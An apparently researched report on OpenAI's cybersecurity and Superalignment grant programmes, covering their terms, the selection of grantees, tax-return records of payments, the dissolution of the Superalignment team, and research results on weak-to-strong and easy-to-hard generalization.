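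The larger change came on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI announced that the programme would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense". The notice is preserved in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, an entry on a site for grant-seekers. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to this work through the grant programme, ten times the original fund. It wanted teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so a newcomer with a good research idea would have struggled to qualify.

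The same announcement introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which OpenAI relaxes some restrictions on using its models for sensitive security work, for people and organisations it has decided to trust. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a program may want to fix the program or break into it, and safeguards that block attackers also hinder people trying to make repairs.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients of the new credits that April. Socket and Semgrep work on securing the outside code that programs use, while Calif and Trail of Bits specialise in finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not say how much each received. All four are security companies, whereas most of the recipients it named in 2024 were university labs.

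In September 2026 OpenAI made a far larger offer, separate from the grant programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) pledged $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber-defence models, with training and technical support, for organisations such as water systems, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. OpenAI had earlier offered American states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with other help, after attacks on water systems. It wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. It did not say how much of the normal price they would still have to pay.

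| Date | Offer | Form | Main recipients | Research funding or product access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $1 million | Credits, cash or equivalents | Researchers and toolmakers | Mostly research funding |
| March 2025 | Microgrants, no announced total | Credits | Researchers | Research funding, limited to OpenAI's models |
| February 2026 | $10 million | Credits | Experienced security teams | Product access |
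| September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Essential services and open-source projects | Product access |

OpenAI's Grid Protectors Program is easy to confuse with these programmes, but it concerns the electricity that OpenAI's data centres use. *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, from November 2026, describes OpenAI's plan to work with utilities on reducing the centres' demand when the grid is under strain. The programme does not offer research grants or protection from hackers.

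### Whom the credits help

Giving away credits also promotes OpenAI's products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money as credit for the company's own products. A utility that spends six months building its security checks around Daybreak may find switching inconvenient when the subsidy runs out. OpenAI also expects the organisations in its trusted-access programme to help it improve its safety systems, and it invites people to show in their grant applications where current models fail at security work.

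The timing of the September offer made the commercial interest more awkward, because OpenAI had recently helped to demonstrate the danger it was offering to defend against. Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, reported that Altman had discussed Daybreak with executives from large power companies while revelations continued about the role of OpenAI's products in a sprawling cyberattack.

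Even so, critical infrastructure organisations need help. They have long lacked the money, staff and time to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Mak notes that regulation may also limit how much of the cost of new technology utilities can recover from customers. OpenAI argues that defenders have a short period in which to use the best models to close security gaps before attackers exploit them. If that is right, a small water company can't wait for the models to get cheaper. Money would not always be enough, because OpenAI restricts its most specialised cyber models to organisations it has approved.

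This is a good argument for giving defenders frontier models, but a weaker one for tying them to a single supplier. A voucher that a utility could spend with any AI company would meet the same need and let it choose the best tool. But OpenAI is unlikely to pay for its competitors' products. Access to its own probably costs it much less than $1 billion, so the realistic alternative may be far less cash.

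The tie to OpenAI's models matters only for some kinds of work. If Trail of Bits uses free credits to find a flaw in a widely used program and the maintainers fix it, every user is safer, no matter whose model found it. Credits suit that task well, but they don't suit research like Berkeley's or studies that compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. The 2026 offers may do more for public security than the 2023 fund could, but very little of that money can pay for independent research.

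Access to a model doesn't fix vulnerabilities by itself, and a small utility may end up with a long list of possible weaknesses that its staff have no time to check. OpenAI acknowledges this, and its pilot with an information-sharing centre for American state and local governments combines access with training and hands-on help. OpenAI also says the goal is to fix vulnerabilities faster, not just to find more of them. The number of flaws that recipients have repaired would therefore measure the programme better than the value of the credits they have used.

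## The Superalignment Fast Grants: terms, applicants and selection

OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023 and pledged $10 million, ten times what it had pledged for either the public-input grants or the cybersecurity grants earlier that year. OpenAI believed that AI systems far more capable than people could arrive within ten years, and it wanted researchers who had never worked on alignment to begin doing so.

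The grants were part of the Superalignment project, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI credits 18 people on the announcement, including both of them. The first listed is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team, who seems to have done much of the organising and wrote on his website that he was "excited to have made this happen". The list also includes a Chris Clark, and a Chris Clark was secretary and treasurer of OpenAI's charity, according to its 2023 tax return. If they are the same person, OpenAI may already have planned to pay some of the grants through the charity.

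### The research OpenAI wanted

On the same day, the team released its first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization. The team trained GPT-4 on a language task using answers from a weak supervisor, a model about as capable as OpenAI's early GPT-2. For comparison, it also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. If GPT-4 merely copied the weak model's answers, it would do no better than that model.

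Collin Burns, one of the researchers, had previewed the results in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), dated five days before the launch. Across 22 language tasks, the stronger models usually beat their supervisors but did clearly worse than when trained on correct answers. The team narrowed the gap by rewarding the stronger model for confident predictions, which made it easier for that model to disagree with the weaker one. With this change, a supervisor that was right about 60% of the time produced a model that was right more than 80% of the time.

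The method had important limits. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that it didn't work on ChatGPT preference data, the kind of data RLHF depends on. Future models may also be better than current ones at imitating their supervisors' mistakes. The team could check GPT-4 against an answer key, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

Burns told his audience that these open problems were a good reason to join in. OpenAI released its code. The experiments needed little computing power and resembled ordinary machine-learning research, so academics could begin without a background in alignment. This helps explain why the grants required no experience in the field.

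OpenAI was "especially excited" to support work on weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of its own paper, so applicants had some reason to favour the company's new direction. The call also covered interpretability, scalable oversight and other subjects, such as honesty, resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

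### The prizes OpenAI dropped

The programme page's old web address contains the words "OpenAI Generalization Prizes", which OpenAI had planned to offer. In his talk, Burns promised over $2 million for the best work building on the paper during the following year, along with $7 million in grants. According to a note above the transcript, OpenAI put the prize money into the Fast Grants instead of offering the prizes.

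The change probably came within days, because OpenAI's announcement on 14 December mentions only grants. The $7 million and the prize money total just over $9 million, so most of the increase to $10 million was money Burns had already promised.

The change was probably good for newcomers, because a prize pays only after the work has succeeded, so a student who needs to rent computers can't use it to get started. The $2 million was also no longer tied to a single OpenAI paper.

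### Eric Schmidt's share

In its launch post on social media, OpenAI said it was announcing the grants "together with" Schmidt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* reproduces the post. *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch story, describes his contribution only as "a portion".

The charity's tax returns suggest that he may have given about half. The charity reported $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023, compared with $1,611 in 2022 and $4,433 in 2024. A gift of about $5 million in 2023, the year of the launch, would cover half of the programme. But the public copy of the return withholds the donor's name, so this evidence is only circumstantial.

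Some entries on the 2023 return fit this explanation less well. OpenAI recorded no money that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose, although applications were still open at the end of the year, so the grants had not been paid. It also counted all the contributions as "public support", although under the form's rules a gift this large from one person should count only in part, unless it comes through a government body or a publicly supported charity.

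Schmidt could have given the money through such a charity, without formal conditions, or OpenAI could have filled in the form incorrectly. He could also have paid the company or the grantees directly, in which case his money would not appear among the charity's contributions. Given the size and timing of the gift, the best estimate is still that he provided half of the pledge, which would make OpenAI's own share about $5 million.

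### What applicants could get

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Projects would last one or two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice for staff at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Applicants had until 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks from the launch. Some had less time because their universities wanted to process the applications first. UTS, for example, set a deadline of 9 February.

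Graduate students could apply for the $150,000 Superalignment Fellowship, half of which was a stipend and half for research costs, including computing. In its FAQ for applicants, OpenAI said it generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students rather than through their universities, so that students could decide how to use it. This wording implies cash rather than API credits. Students who needed more computing power could apply for an ordinary grant instead.

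The direct payments suited OpenAI's belief that graduate students can make large contributions on their own. A student with $75,000 for research doesn't have to persuade a supervisor to pay for an unusual experiment. The weakness of the award was that it lasted only one year. A doctorate takes several, so a student who changed subject because of the fellowship would have needed other support afterwards unless OpenAI renewed it.

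OpenAI required grantees only to email a brief progress update every quarter and make their results public at the end of the grant. It also offered them contact with its own researchers through a shared Slack workspace and office hours. That contact could be valuable to someone new to alignment, since much of the relevant knowledge was inside a few companies, but it could also draw independent researchers towards the questions that interested OpenAI's staff.

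The commitments varied in firmness. The table sets them out with the evidence that could show whether OpenAI and its grantees kept them.

| Commitment | Who had to act | How firm it was | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make $10 million in grants | OpenAI and Schmidt | Firm | Tax returns and recipients' announcements |
| Reply within four weeks of the deadline | OpenAI | Firm | Dated letters or emails to applicants |
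| Send a progress email every quarter | Grantees | A request | Private emails |
| Make results public at the end of the grant | Grantees | An expectation | Papers, code and acknowledgments |
| Invite winners to a Slack workspace with OpenAI staff and other alignment researchers | OpenAI | Firm | Grantees' accounts |
| Hold office hours with OpenAI researchers | OpenAI | A plan | Grantees' accounts |
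| Continue the fellowship after its first year | OpenAI | A hope, if the first year went well | A second call for applications |

To meet several of these commitments, OpenAI needed staff to read the quarterly emails, answer questions on Slack and argue for a second year of fellowships. The Superalignment team was the obvious group to do this, but OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, three months after applications closed.

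### How many people applied

The best figures for the acceptance rate come from the winners' universities. Courtney Clayton, who writes for the University of Virginia's engineering school, reported that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* gives a rate "below 2%". Both universities probably got their figures from OpenAI, so Oxford's adds little independent support. OpenAI's earlier grants were similarly competitive. About 1% of applicants to the public-input programme succeeded, and just under 3% of those to the cybersecurity programme.

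The large number of applications suggests that OpenAI was right to expect interest from outside the small field of alignment. It is weaker evidence of how much good research lacked funding, because OpenAI required no experience and asked for a short application, so researchers in neighbouring fields could apply with little effort.

Funding every proposal at even the $100,000 minimum would have cost $270 million. OpenAI must have turned down some good proposals, unless nearly all of them were poor.

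If OpenAI awarded the full $10 million, its 50 grants averaged $200,000, the amount that Yu Meng, an assistant professor at Virginia, received. Individual grants could still have varied widely. Fifty grants at the $100,000 minimum would total $5 million, leaving at most $5 million to make some of them larger, so OpenAI could have made no more than two grants at the $2 million maximum.

It is also unclear whether the 50 grants included student fellowships. If 20 of them were fellowships, for example, those would have cost $3 million and the other 30 grants would have averaged about $233,000. If the fellowships were in addition to the 50, the 50 would have averaged less than $200,000.

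### How OpenAI chose

OpenAI has not named the reviewers or published a scoring method. It had said that its staff and outside experts jointly chose the recipients of the public-input grants, but it described no such arrangement for the Fast Grants. The Superalignment team probably did much of the reviewing, since several of its members had organised the programme.

OpenAI's advice to applicants is the closest thing to a set of selection criteria. OpenAI asked them to describe their background, what they planned to do, and why the work mattered for alignment. It valued proposals that were "concrete, clear, and concise", and suggested putting longer material in a link or attachment. The advice didn't cover how OpenAI would weigh a safe project against a risky one, or an established lab against a newcomer.

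The timetable left little room for careful review. OpenAI had promised replies within four weeks, by 17 March 2024. At 15 minutes per proposal, reading all 2,700 once would have taken one person 675 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Meeting the deadline would have required more than four people working full-time. OpenAI must have used a larger group, rejected many applications very quickly, or taken longer than planned.

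The date of the decisions is not public. Oxford wrote in its announcement that the programme had begun "last year", so OpenAI had chosen at least some winners by the end of 2024. This does not show whether it met the March deadline.

The Virginia and Oxford awards fit the subjects in the call. Meng's project was about training models on incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, which is close to the weak-to-strong problem. He also planned to compare training data from people with data from AI models, and to study how training should change as human knowledge grows.

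Philip Torr's group at Oxford proposed to study the internal reasoning of language models through mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the interpretability research that the call had asked for. The proposal centered on the research agenda of Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student whose work the grant would fund. OpenAI thus supported a student's own ideas through an ordinary grant as well as through the fellowship.

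These cases can't show how well OpenAI chose overall. Universities have good reason to advertise a competitive award, but they don't publish the proposals that OpenAI rejected, and the other 48 of the 50 choices could be quite different.

### Speed and openness compared with other funders

There appears to be no full public list of the 50 winners. The charity's tax return, whose entries Kindora reproduces, lists some of the institutions that received Superalignment grants but not the researchers.

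The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023, also with over $10 million, was more open about its grants. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* names OpenAI and Schmidt among the fund's backers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, publicly announces the grantees. In its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it reports choosing one group from over 100 proposals.

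There is a reasonable case for keeping graduate students' names private, since some may not want to advertise a link with OpenAI, especially before their research has produced anything. But university labs are usually keen to announce their grants. OpenAI could have listed the labs with the size and subject of each award, and given only a total for the students. Other funders could then have seen which subjects still needed money, and outsiders could have followed each lab's project to its results.

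The Fast Grants' planned schedule was faster than that of the Alignment Project, the British government's later research fund. OpenAI planned to answer applicants about three months after announcing the programme. The Alignment Project launched in July 2025, and the UK AISI announced its first 60 awardees about seven months later, in February 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to the British fund, because OpenAI was promising private replies and the UK AISI was publishing a list of winners. Still, researchers deciding whether to hire someone or take another job would have preferred an answer after three months to one after seven.

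## The end of the Superalignment team and the record of payments

The team behind the Fast Grants lasted five months after OpenAI announced the grants. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the company then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

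Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. There is a reasonable case for this, since safety researchers may have more influence if they work beside the people who train the models. It was less helpful to the grantees, because no single team was clearly responsible for supporting them anymore.

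Several people closely connected with the grants also left. Aschenbrenner, the first person credited on the announcement, had left in April. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had left by late August (Fortune 2024). Burns had promised most of the money in his December talk, and Kirchner and Wu were two of his co-authors on the weak-to-strong paper.

Sutskever had in practice been absent for longer. In November 2023 he and other members of the charity's board fired Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, and people familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever no longer helped direct it. He was therefore probably not involved in the grants by 14 December, when OpenAI announced them and listed him in the credits.

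Chris Clark, the charity's treasurer and secretary, may have left during 2024 too. On the 2024 return, OpenAI reported that the charity paid him $12,933, down from $50,000 in 2023, while his pay from related companies roughly halved. Either a mid-year departure or shorter hours would explain both figures. He was the charity's only employee that year, so it had almost no staff of its own to look after grantees.

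### The computing power that never came

When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to this. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. Some of the sources said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had been there from the start.

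In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who worked on or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained about the shortfall to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the report at length in *OpenAI #16*.

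The gap between 20% and 1–2% is a little smaller than it looks, because the two figures are shares of different totals. The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company has since bought a great deal more. The team was also never told how to spread its share over the four years. If the promise meant 5% a year and OpenAI's computing power had tripled, the team would have had under 2% of the new total. But this is the most generous reading, and the people who spoke to Kahn did not think OpenAI had come near keeping the promise on any reading. Murati's reported answer also suggests that the leadership had given up on it.

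OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's public criticism. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Their plan emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. The Fast Grants were meant for research on future models, so OpenAI's priorities were moving away from the work it had just agreed to fund.

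That summer, senators asked in a letter published by the US Senate (2024) whether OpenAI still planned to honour the 20% commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, according to NDTV (2024). Altman then described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

This could involve more computing power than the 2023 promise, because it isn't limited to what OpenAI had in July 2023. But it is much easier to meet, since a company could count the routine safety testing of its products. OpenAI could also argue that the original four years don't end until July 2027. Even so, the promise failed for the team that was relying on the computing power, because the team had lost its chance to use it by May 2024.

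OpenAI's failure to supply the team with chips is weak evidence about what happened to the grants. The team had to compete with OpenAI's products for chips every quarter, whereas paying a university required only money, and OpenAI's charity had $20.7 million in cash at the start of 2024.

### What the charity paid in 2024

The charity paid $7,610,333 in grants in 2024, nearly three times its 2023 total. OpenAI labelled fourteen of the payments "Superalignment Research Grant" on Schedule I. They went to thirteen institutions, with Michigan receiving two.

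| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
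| University of Michigan | $170,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| University of Michigan | $102,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

All of this was cash. OpenAI entered zero for every recipient in the schedule's column for non-cash help, such as API credits. Kindora's list matches the schedule line by line, but its late dates wrongly suggest that OpenAI was still making Superalignment payments the year after it dissolved the team.

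Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon together received 39% of the money, and the five largest recipients received 68%. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its open language models, was the only recipient that doesn't train students. These figures don't show whether OpenAI neglected newcomers to alignment, because a well-known university can employ many researchers who have never worked on the subject, and the return doesn't identify them.

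The Virginia payment on the list can be checked against the university's announcement of a $200,000 award for Yu Meng. The amounts match, so in this case OpenAI's charity paid the whole award in cash within the year.

The other eight grants totaled $2,683,333, with $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety. The remaining $1.35 million paid for work outside safety research, including farming, education and economic opportunity. Safety in the narrower sense therefore made up about 82% of the charity's giving in 2024. In 2023 it made up 13% if one counts only the Center for AI Safety, or about a quarter if one also counts Duke's research on AI morality.

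The return does not give the dates of payments within the year. Applications closed on 18 February, so OpenAI must have paid the fourteen grants between then and the end of December, but some or all of the money could have gone out before the team ended in May. The return does show that the team's end did not stop these payments.

### The other half of the pledge

OpenAI pledged $10 million and, according to Virginia, funded 50 proposals. The 2024 return accounts for 49% of the money and at least 14 of the awards, which leaves $5,073,000 and up to 36 awards unaccounted for. The number of missing awards could be smaller, because a large payment such as Berkeley's might combine grants to several labs, or larger, if the 50 did not include the student fellowships.

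The other evidence doesn't fit the idea that OpenAI paid two-year grants in two halves, even though twice $4,927,000 is $9,854,000, very close to the $10 million pledge. Virginia received its full award at once, and if the fourteen grants had used up nearly the whole pledge, almost nothing would have been left for the other 36.

The charity's balance sheet is also evidence against large unpaid instalments. A charity that makes a firm promise of money normally records the unpaid part as a debt, which Form 990 lists as "grants payable". OpenAI left that line blank for the end of 2024, and the charity's total debts were $616,733, about an eighth of the missing sum. The charity could still have planned further payments that depended on a grantee's progress, since such conditional promises need not appear as debts.

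More likely, someone else paid for many of the remaining awards. Oxford announced a grant for Philip Torr's group, but the charity reported no grants to foreign organisations in 2024, so Oxford's money must have come from another payer or in another year. The charity was able to make grants abroad, since it had paid four foreign organisations in 2023.

OpenAI had hoped to pay the computing half of each fellowship directly to the student, but the charity reported no grants to individuals in 2024. The $150,000 payments to Cornell and Pennsylvania match the full value of a fellowship, so OpenAI may have sent some fellowships through universities. The payments could equally be ordinary grants, which started at $100,000.

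The sums are consistent with the charity paying American institutions and the company paying students and foreign labs. If OpenAI awarded the full $10 million and there were 36 other awards, those averaged about $141,000, compared with $352,000 for the fourteen on the return. For example, twenty fellowships at $150,000 would have cost $3 million and left about $130,000 each for sixteen small grants. OpenAI could therefore have met its pledge in full, with the missing half going to many small awards, but it could also have awarded less than $10 million.

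The company's giving is harder to trace for 2024 than for 2023, because OpenAI reported a total for its for-profit companies' grants and API credits on its 2023 return but not on its 2024 return. If the company paid the remaining $5 million, the best public evidence would be announcements by the recipients.

Some of the payments may also have been made after 2024. The charity had $14.1 million in cash at the end of that year, more than enough to cover them. Any grants it made in 2025 belong on its 2025 return. OpenAI signed the previous two returns in mid-November of the following year, so on that schedule it would not have signed the 2025 return until November 2026.

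### Whose money the charity spent

The charity paid out $4,927,000 in Superalignment grants, $96,159 less than the $5,023,159 it had received in contributions the year before. If most of those contributions came from Schmidt, the simplest explanation is that he gave his half of the pledge to the charity, which passed nearly all of it on to American institutions in 2024, and that OpenAI's half was to come from the company.

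The near match makes this account more plausible but does not prove it, since even an exact match might have been a coincidence. The charity already had $18.6 million in net assets, so it could have paid for the grants without Schmidt's gift.

The charity's finances are better evidence that the company did not cover the charity's spending that year. In 2024 the charity took in $691,271, nearly all of it investment income, and spent $7.8 million. It paid for the grants out of money it already had, and its net assets fell by $7.1 million.

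If the account is right, Schmidt gave most of the money in the best-documented part of the pledge, and the part with no public record of payment is OpenAI's own money. The tax returns, which look like fairly good evidence of OpenAI's generosity, would then mainly be evidence that it passed on Schmidt's gift. OpenAI may still have paid its own part.

### The Center for AI Safety

The charity's two payments to the Center for AI Safety were separate from the Fast Grants. The first came in 2023, before OpenAI had chosen any Superalignment grantees. Both are labeled "Research to ensure AI Safety", which is broad enough to cover nearly any research the center does, whereas the Fast Grants paid for particular proposals. Each payment was $333,333, larger than nine of the fourteen Superalignment payments.

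If these payments were instalments of a three-year, $1 million award, the last third would have been due in 2025. Duke's grants are a reason for caution, since the charity made Duke two payments of the same size and then paid it nothing in 2024.

The charity also left the line for grants payable blank at the end of both 2023 and 2024. If OpenAI had made the center a firm three-year promise in 2023, the charity should normally have recorded a debt of $666,666 at the end of that year and half that amount a year later. OpenAI may have attached conditions to the later payments, or it may have decided each year whether to give again. If it decided each year, the absence of a third payment would not be a broken promise.

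### The promises to grantees

OpenAI had offered its grantees more than money, but the tax returns are of little use for checking whether it provided the rest. For example, it had promised to answer applicants by 17 March 2024, but the returns list payments only by year, so they can't show when it replied.

The invitation to a shared Slack workspace was probably the easiest promise to keep. If OpenAI chose the winners on schedule, the team had about two months to invite them before OpenAI disbanded it. Setting up a workspace takes an afternoon, but keeping it useful is much harder because experienced researchers have to keep answering questions throughout the grants, which lasted two years for some projects.

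Office hours would have depended even more on particular people. A grantee working on weak-to-strong generalization would have wanted to talk to someone who had run the original experiments. By late August 2024 at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's authors had left OpenAI, including Burns, Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI still employed other alignment researchers, and those it had reassigned could have held office hours from their new teams. The departures make it less likely that grantees got the support they expected, but they are not evidence that OpenAI withdrew it. The grantees could confirm whether they received it.

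OpenAI had only hoped to fund a second fellowship year, on the condition that the first went well. A student who started in autumn 2024 would have finished the first year in autumn 2025, so the 2024 return would include no payment for a second year even if OpenAI renewed every fellowship. The Safety Fellowship that OpenAI launched in 2026 is a new and much shorter programme, so it doesn't count as a renewal.

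There is slight evidence that OpenAI has not held another round of the Fast Grants. Kindora lists several OpenAI programmes open to applicants, in areas such as cybersecurity and biodefence, but none for superalignment. However, a list of open calls would not include a round that had already closed. OpenAI's commitments to applicants concerned the grants and fellowships then on offer, so holding only one round would not have broken them.

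The departures could also have made grantees less likely to keep their side of the agreement. With the team gone, no one might have followed up with a grantee who stopped sending the quarterly emails. But academics have reasons to publish their results even when no funder is checking.

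## What the Superalignment grants produced

At least two research papers credit the Superalignment grants in their acknowledgments. In one, a team led from Carnegie Mellon tested whether a model that people have taught only about easy problems can learn to judge hard ones. The other, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), covers technical questions that arise in governing AI. One of its authors had support from Stanford and a Superalignment grant.

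Carnegie Mellon and Stanford are both on the charity's list of 2024 payments, so the two papers probably come from grants already on record. They are a minimum count, and too few to show what the 50 awards produced. Some projects were due to last two years, so their final papers may not appear until late 2026 or 2027.

OpenAI especially wanted to fund work on weak-to-strong generalization. Theorists at Berkeley, Michigan and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago have published on it, and all three institutions received Superalignment grants. The grants may not have funded these papers, because large departments have many sources of money and the subject soon attracted researchers who had no grant. The papers still help show whether OpenAI backed a promising idea.

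### The experiment behind the grants

In their 2023 experiment, Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model (the student) on labels from a smaller one (the weak teacher). They compared the student with a "strong ceiling", the same large model trained on correct answers.

They expressed the result as the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

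If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 81%, the student has recovered (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21/30, or 70% of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score zero, and one that did worse would score below zero.

The measure can make a small improvement look large. If the teacher gets 88% right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 89.5%, the student recovers 75% of the gap by gaining 1.5 percentage points. A student can also score high and still make many mistakes. The student in the first example gets almost one question in five wrong.

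In OpenAI's summary of the experiment, Burns and his colleagues reported that a teacher at the level of GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 close to the performance of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 correctly answered some hard problems that the teacher had got wrong. This is possible because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The teacher's labels may only need to indicate which of GPT-4's abilities to use. If the same holds for future models, people could bring out good behaviour that they could not demonstrate or fully check themselves.

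### Learning to judge hard problems from easy ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the Carnegie Mellon team assumed that people can label easy problems reliably but can't label hard ones at all. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the teacher labels hard problems but often gets them wrong. The team presents the work as an approach to scalable oversight.

Their main test used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They gave the models worked solutions to the easy problems but only the questions for the hard ones.

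Sun and colleagues trained some models to write solutions and others, called evaluators, to score them. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A student who could not have come up with a proof may still notice that one step divides by zero. An evaluator trained only on easy problems might therefore still be useful on hard ones, even if a model trained on the same problems could not solve them.

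An evaluator can judge whether the final answer is likely to be right, or whether each step is sound. The team tried both kinds and a combination. They then used the scores to choose between many attempts at the same problem, by a method called weighted voting:

1. The solution-writing model produces a large number of solutions.
2. The evaluator scores the steps of each solution, and the scores are multiplied together, so one doubtful step pulls down the whole solution.
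3. Solutions with the same final answer pool their scores, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For example, six of ten solutions might give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while the other four give 15 and score 0.5 each. A majority vote would choose 12, but weighted voting would choose 15, because the scores for 15 add up to 2.0 and those for 12 add up to 1.2.

The models were versions of Llemma, an openly available model for mathematics. The larger version, with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right using weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 256 solutions had reached at most 46.0% for a model of that size trained on the easy problems. When Sun and colleagues compared the two methods with equal numbers of solutions, weighted voting consistently did better, and its advantage was greater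 on the harder problems.

A 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the results of the 34-billion-parameter model. This is probably the most relevant finding for superalignment, because a smaller model usefully checked the work of one almost five times its size.

Sun and colleagues got similar results on programming problems. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model and an evaluator on introductory problems, then tested them on 100 other introductory problems and 400 harder ones. When the model wrote one solution per problem, it fully solved 19 of the harder problems. When the evaluator picked the best of 16 solutions for each problem, the number rose to 35.

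### A smaller gain from training

Because choosing between solutions doesn't change the model that writes them, Sun and colleagues also tried using the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This would matter more for alignment if it worked. The table gives the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter models on the mathematics test, with one solution per problem.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
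|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all questions with the evaluator's scores | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Solutions to problems at every level | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The model with human-style supervision only on easy problems did better overall than the one with solutions at every difficulty level. It also slightly beat the best earlier reinforcement learning result, 33.0%, which had used supervision at every level. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that supervision on easy tasks can carry over to hard ones.

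But nearly all of the gain came on the easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Reinforcement learning raised the number of hard problems solved from 39 to 42, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second run with different training data, the number rose from 32 to 39, which is a little more encouraging.

The evaluator's scores on hard questions may not have helped. With another training method, a model that practised only on easy questions got exactly the same results as the best model in the table. When the team added the hard questions to that training, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%, below where it started.

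These results also show a problem with "performance gap recovered", the OpenAI measure that Sun and colleagues chose not to use. Treating the model trained on easy solutions as the teacher and the model trained on every level as the ceiling gives a score of (34.0 − 28.8) / (31.4 − 28.8), or 200%. The score exceeds 100% because the supposed ceiling was only what one training method could achieve.

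The experiment also differs from real superalignment because the "human" solutions to the easy problems came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which are more capable than Llemma. A superhuman model would be learning from people less capable than itself. The paper is good evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems can help select better answers to hard ones, but weak evidence that it can be used to train a model to solve them.

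### Why a student can outperform its teacher

Other researchers have since studied why weak-to-strong generalization happens. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) offer one explanation based on the training data. They divide what a model can learn into easy patterns, which both the weak and strong models can use, and hard patterns, which only the strong model can use.

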